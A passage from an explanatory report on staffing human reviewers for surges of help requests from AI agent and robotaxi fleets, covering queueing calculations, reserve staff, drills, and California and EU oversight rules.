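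A trial on a few agents is stronger protection because it shows what the decision actually does. It can still miss an error that affects only some cases. If the decision is wrong for one agent in ten, a trial on 10 random agents reveals this 65% of the time, and a trial on 30 about 96%. The trial should therefore include every kind of agent in the group. CrowdStrike's earlier updates had worked on customers' computers, but none of them had used the 21st field.

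The result of a trial also has to appear before the operator goes ahead with the rest. A second payment to the same supplier shows up in the bank's records within minutes, but a wrong tax code may not show up until the following year. When an error could take that long to appear, a trial offers almost no protection, and a second reviewer is worth more.

Easy reversal limits the damage when both checks fail. The operator has to record which agents received the decision and what they changed, and test that the reversal works from the state a wrong decision would leave them in. CrowdStrike withdrew its file within 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often couldn't stay on long enough to receive the good one. If an action can't be undone and its result won't be visible for weeks, reviewers should decide each case individually, and the agents should hold it until a reviewer is free.

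## Reserve staff, drills and legal requirements

Pausing agents and making bulk decisions leave fewer requests for people to answer, but some will still need a person quickly. An operator can keep extra reviewers in reserve for these requests. Reviewers who can start immediately cost more than those who need time to arrive.

### How large a surge can a team absorb?

Solving the clearing-time formula for f gives the share of the fleet that can ask for help at once and get answers within a time T:

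f = (cμ − λ)T / N

Fourteen reviewers can handle 40 extra requests an hour, or 10 in 15 minutes, so with a 15-minute deadline they can absorb a surge from 1% of the 1,000 agents. To absorb a surge from 20%, the operator needs 76 more reviewers, for a total of 90. Staffing those 76 positions around the clock takes about 666,000 staff-hours a year, more than five times the original team's hours.

| Team and method | Share of the fleet answered within 15 minutes |
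| --- | --- |
| 14 reviewers | 1% |
| 14 reviewers, with enough agents paused to halve new requests | 2.3% |
| 14 reviewers, with ordinary requests left waiting | 3.5% |
| 28 reviewers | 4.5% |
| 14 reviewers who take 3 minutes per request | 4.5% |
| 14 reviewers, with a prompt bulk decision that settles 90% of the surge | 10% |
| 90 reviewers | 20% |

The bulk decision helps more than doubling the team, but only if someone recognizes the cause within a few minutes. An operator should therefore calculate f for both a familiar fault and one that nobody understands yet, and recalculate as the fleet grows. With 10,000 agents and the 113 reviewers that the square-root rule gives, f falls to 0.3%.

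### Weighing idle staff against late answers

Economists call choosing the size of a reserve a newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. The seller should keep adding papers to the order until the expected revenue from the last one just covers its cost. An operator can add reserve reviewers in the same way.

Suppose a reviewer costs $40 an hour, so a position that is always filled costs about $350,000 a year. One reviewer answers 2.5 requests in 15 minutes. If k is the number of surges a year that are too large for the team without that person, and L is the loss from one late answer, the position is worth filling if

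2.5 × k × L > $350,000

Suppose also that the example fleet has 12 surges a year. Eight of them stop 50 agents, three stop 100 and one stops 200.

| Reserve reviewers | Surges a year that need them | Loss per late answer that justifies them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 16 | 12 | $12,000 |
| Next 20 | 4 | $35,000 |
| Next 40 | 1 | $140,000 |

If a late answer costs $20,000, the operator should keep 16 people in reserve and accept some late answers in four surges a year. If it costs $50,000, the operator should keep 36. A better fallback that cut that cost from $50,000 to $20,000 would save 20 positions, or $7 million a year.

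The calculation assumes that every late answer does the same harm, so it probably undervalues the last 40 reviewers. Doubling the number of stopped cars can more than triple the number of closed streets, so each late answer may do more harm in the largest surges.

The number of large surges is also hard to estimate. If an operator has seen one in three years, the true rate could plausibly be anything from one every 60 years to three every two years, so it makes sense to try several values of k and see whether the answer changes.

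### When the arrival rate is uncertain

The same reasoning applies to ordinary shifts if the operator can't predict the arrival rate well. In *Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty* (2010), Bassamboo, Randhawa and Zeevi study a queue in which customers may give up waiting and the average arrival rate is itself random, for example because of forecasting errors. The operator then faces both chance variation in arrivals around the average and the possibility that the average differs from the forecast.

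To see whether forecast error or random bunching matters more, the operator compares the typical forecast error, as a share of the average, with 1/√a, where a is the offered load. If the forecast error is much smaller, the square-root rule still works. If it is much larger, the rule fails, but Bassamboo and colleagues show that a simple newsvendor calculation is accurate even though it ignores random bunching.

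For the example fleet, the threshold is 1/√10, or about 32%, so a forecast error of 20% is tolerable. For 10,000 agents, the threshold is only 10%. Suppose their hourly request rate is normally distributed with an average of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200. In about a quarter of all hours, requests would then arrive faster than 113 reviewers could answer them. If an hour of idle time costs a tenth as much as an hour of work left undone, the newsvendor rule gives a team of 126 reviewers, which would fall short in only 10% of hours.

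With shared faults, the arrival rate is normal for weeks and then many times higher for a few minutes, which is a more extreme kind of uncertainty than moderate variation around a forecast. The newsvendor reasoning still works, but the operator has to use the actual sizes and frequencies of surges, as in the table above, because a mean and a standard deviation would hide them.

### Four kinds of reserve

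The table compares four ways to provide 76 extra people when 200 agents request help at once. It assumes the starting times, on-call pay of $5 an hour, and 40 hours of training a year for each cross-trained employee.

| Reserve | Time before they start | All 200 answered after | Yearly cost per position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On duty and idle | None | 15 min | $350,000 |
| Cross-trained staff with other jobs | 10 min | 25 min | $7,000 |
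| Pool shared by five operators | 20 min | 34 min | $70,000 |
| On call at home | 45 min | 58 min | $44,000 |

Only people who are already on duty can meet a 15-minute deadline. Power grids rely on standing reserves for the same reason. Under North American reliability standards, grid operators hold enough reserve to cover the largest single loss of supply they expect, and they must normally restore the balance within 15 minutes. Keeping people in reserve costs less if they have useful work that can wait. Sixteen people who normally check agents' finished results could move to the queue at once, which would only delay some checks by a day.

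Cross-trained staff are cheap, but the operator has to choose people whose own work doesn't increase in the same incident. For a robotaxi fleet, trainers or quality reviewers would be a better choice than customer support agents, because passengers call customer support when the cars stop. Social media companies can similarly move moderators from routine reports to a crisis.

On-call staff suit work that can wait an hour or more, and the checking and repairs needed after many agents fail at once. American nuclear plants use them to supplement the crew on shift, and federal guidance generally allows them 60 or 90 minutes to arrive. Waymo told California regulators that it has incident managers on duty around the clock to coordinate its response, and more than 100 specialists available at any hour for its most serious incidents. It did not say how quickly the specialists can start or whether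 any of them can answer the cars' requests.

A shared pool works well when its members have trouble at different times. If five operators each have four 15-minute surges a year at random times, the chance that a given surge overlaps with another member's is about 0.1%. Electric utilities rely on the same principle when they lend each other repair crews after storms, although crews may need a day or more to arrive.

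The pool helps much less if all five operators use the same model provider and that provider fails. Their own 70 reviewers and the pool's 76 would then need just over an hour to clear the combined 1,000 requests, even if everyone started immediately. That is better than the five hours each operator would need alone, but far longer than the 15-minute deadline allows. Operators that want to share a pool should look for partners with different model providers, cloud services and locations, and agree beforehand who gets help first. The borrowed reviewers also need accounts, training and permission to see another company's data before an emergency.

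### A drill that could fail

A useful drill adds a realistic surge of requests to the queue at a time the reviewers don't know in advance. For the example fleet, the operator could send 200 simulated requests in one minute, most of them with the same cause. A few should have a different cause, such as a stolen password, to test whether reviewers wrongly include them in a bulk decision. Ordinary requests should keep arriving, and someone should be ready to end the drill if it delays the response to a real emergency.

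The operator should also disconnect some of the simulated agents to test whether their fallbacks work without a central server and whether reviewers notice that they have gone silent. The reviewers' usual chat channel or telephone line should be disabled too, because the same outage could take it down.

The drill should include a real call to the on-call staff. If each person has a 70% chance of responding, the operator needs a list of about 120 people to be 95% sure of getting 76. This assumes that they respond independently, which is doubtful on a holiday night, when many may be away at once.

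Speed alone is a poor measure of success in a drill because hurried reviewers may approve everything. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A drill should therefore include requests that reviewers ought to refuse. With 40 such requests, the operator can estimate the share that reviewers catch to within about 15 percentage points, which is enough to detect a large drop in quality but not a small one.

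A tabletop exercise, in which managers talk through an imagined incident, is cheaper than a live drill. It can reveal that two teams each expect the other to order a pause, or that nobody has the police dispatcher's number, but it can't show how long 200 requests would take. An hour-long live drill for 90 people every three months uses 360 staff-hours a year, a tiny fraction of the cost of the standing reserve it tests.

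### Why average response time is a poor test

Floods barely change the mean wait over a year. If 200 requests take five hours to clear, they add about 500 hours of waiting in total. Across the example fleet's 876,000 requests a year, that raises the mean from 16 seconds to 18.

San Francisco dispatchers' calls to Waymo during the December 2025 blackout show the same problem on a smaller scale. The 31 calls that SFMTA recorded lasted five minutes on average, but one took 53 minutes and the other 30 averaged less than three and a half minutes.

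Percentages measured over a long period can also hide failures during a surge. Suppose a rule requires 90% of responses to be on time, and an operator responds to 1,000 incidents a year. It could be late for 100 of them, including every one on the night of a blackout, and still pass. A better test sets a limit for each surge, such as requiring reviewers to answer 95% of requests within 15 minutes when 20% of the fleet sends requests at once. The operator should also report the longest wait and the number of requests that expired, because average response times leave out requests that nobody answered.

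### California's rules for telephones and fleets

California has the most detailed requirements, but they cover calls from emergency services more than requests from vehicles. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules approved on April 28, some effective immediately and others in later months. Companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. When officials close an area to automated vehicles during an emergency, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message.

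Meeting the 30-second requirement would take fairly few staff. Two or three people with no other duties could probably have answered nearly all of the dispatchers' calls promptly during the blackout, even while the queue of requests from the cars kept growing.

Even if the hotline answers promptly, someone still has to move the car. When a stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance that evening, city staff first called the hotline at 5:28 pm, according to SFMTA. They called again 27 minutes later to ask when a field team would arrive.

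The California DMV had been working on the rules for two years, according to Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, so they were not mainly a response to the blackout. The blackout did come before the last round of changes, though. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department published its second set of revisions from January 21 to February 5, 2026.

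The rules also let the department limit a company's fleet size, operating area and speed, or the weather in which its cars may drive. In November 2026, it banned Waymo from state freeways after several incidents, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban concerned freeway safety, not staffing, but a limit on fleet size would be an obvious remedy for an operator whose reviewers can't keep up.

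### A staffing ratio that did not become law

California lawmakers came close to setting the number of reviewers directly. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, an early version of Senate Bill 1246 would have required one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles, and technicians at the scene within 10 minutes. By May 2026, the Legislature was considering one assistant or driver for every five vehicles and a 20-minute limit that technicians would have to meet at least 90% of the time.

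One reviewer for every five agents would give the example fleet 200 reviewers, enough to handle a surge from almost half the agents within 15 minutes. On an ordinary day, they would be busy 5% of the time. At the same ratio, the 829 Waymos that drove in the blackout area would have needed 166 people if all the cars had been out at once, more than twice the roughly 70 people Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later.

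Reason Foundation objected that the bill replaced performance-based rules with arbitrary prescriptions. This is a fair criticism of the ratio, which doesn't depend on how often vehicles need help or how long each request takes. Two companies with the same number of cars would have to hire the same number of people, even if one company's cars rarely needed help and the other's needed it constantly. But a performance rule needs a test of how reviewers perform in a surge, and the final law doesn't include one.

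The bill became law on September 30, 2026, and takes effect on July 1, 2028. The official summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) mentions no staffing ratio. It describes these main duties:

- Companies need enough communications capacity for the maximum number of remote sessions at the same time.
- In a fleetwide failure that could create a traffic hazard or impede emergency services, they must immediately tell local authorities where their vehicles are and what condition they are in.
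- If staff can't recover the vehicles remotely, the company must send technicians where appropriate.
- Every quarter, companies must report technicians' response times and how they responded to fleetwide failures, and the state will publish summary statistics.

The communications capacity requirement could be weaker than it sounds. If "maximum" means the number of sessions the existing staff can run, an operator with 14 reviewers needs only 14 connections, however many vehicles are waiting. The law also requires remote drivers to be in the United States. Earlier versions applied this to remote assistants too. Waymo's overseas staff are assistants who give advice, so the final wording probably doesn't affect them.

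### Emergency plans and missing figures

In its February filing, San Francisco's SFMTA asked state regulators to go further and require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet and reflect how the company has performed in real emergencies. Companies would have to consult public agencies on drafts and update the plans as they expand. They would also have to join tabletop exercises and, if asked, exercises on the road. The city wants these duties to be mandatory because it has found companies most cooperative when they are waiting for a permit.

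Waymo opposed new rules about the blackout in this proceeding, arguing that it had already identified improvements. Even with fixes for blackouts, the company would still need to test whether it can handle an unfamiliar kind of surge.

The California Public Utilities Commission has so far done little with the city's request. Its proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026), dated September 4, covers exemptions, permit reinstatement, operating areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles. Emergency plans are not among its topics, but the proceeding remains open.

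San Diego's transit agency raised a similar concern when it protested Waymo's expansion, citing the blackout and the risk that stopped cars would block buses and trolley tracks. It also got no direct answer. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission replied that road safety was the DMV's responsibility and that broader policy belonged in the commission's rulemaking. But they asked Waymo how it protects riders and the public during major disruptions, and approved the expansion after it described its incident teams, operational measures and messages to riders.

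Outsiders can't check whether any of these companies has enough reviewers. The capacity measure requires the number of vehicles, the number of reviewers, the arrival rate and the handling time. For Waymo, the public has only the number of vehicles and a single figure for the number of reviewers. At the city's March hearing, the company declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, according to SFCTA.

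Seven companies withheld their rates of remote help when Senator Edward J. Markey sent them letters. His office notes that no federal standards govern remote assistance. The quarterly reports under California's new law will cover fleetwide failures and technicians' response times, but the summary doesn't list the rate of ordinary requests, which would show how much spare time reviewers have before a surge.

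### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main rule on human oversight, applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants or decide who receives public benefits. Many software agents fall outside this category. The Act also leaves road vehicles largely to separate EU legislation, so Article 14 doesn't directly govern robotaxi fleets.

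Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Among other things, the overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article limits how long an output can wait for review or sets a general number of reviewers. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 requires at least two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with limited exceptions.

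The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its original timetable applied Article 14 to these uses from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Operators therefore need to check the current date for their type of system.

Besanson's waiting-time test is a sensible reading of Article 14, but it is one researcher's interpretation, and Besanson stresses that a system built to meet it is not automatically compliant. If courts adopt the test, an operator whose reviewers respond promptly on ordinary days could still fail it when many agents go wrong at once.

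Besanson's remedy of refusing any action that nobody reviews in time works for a purchase order. But if 200 agents are waiting for permission to pay people's benefits, refusing all the payments would harm the people the oversight should protect. An operator with such a system needs enough reviewers to meet the deadline, or a fallback such as continuing existing payments until someone can decide.
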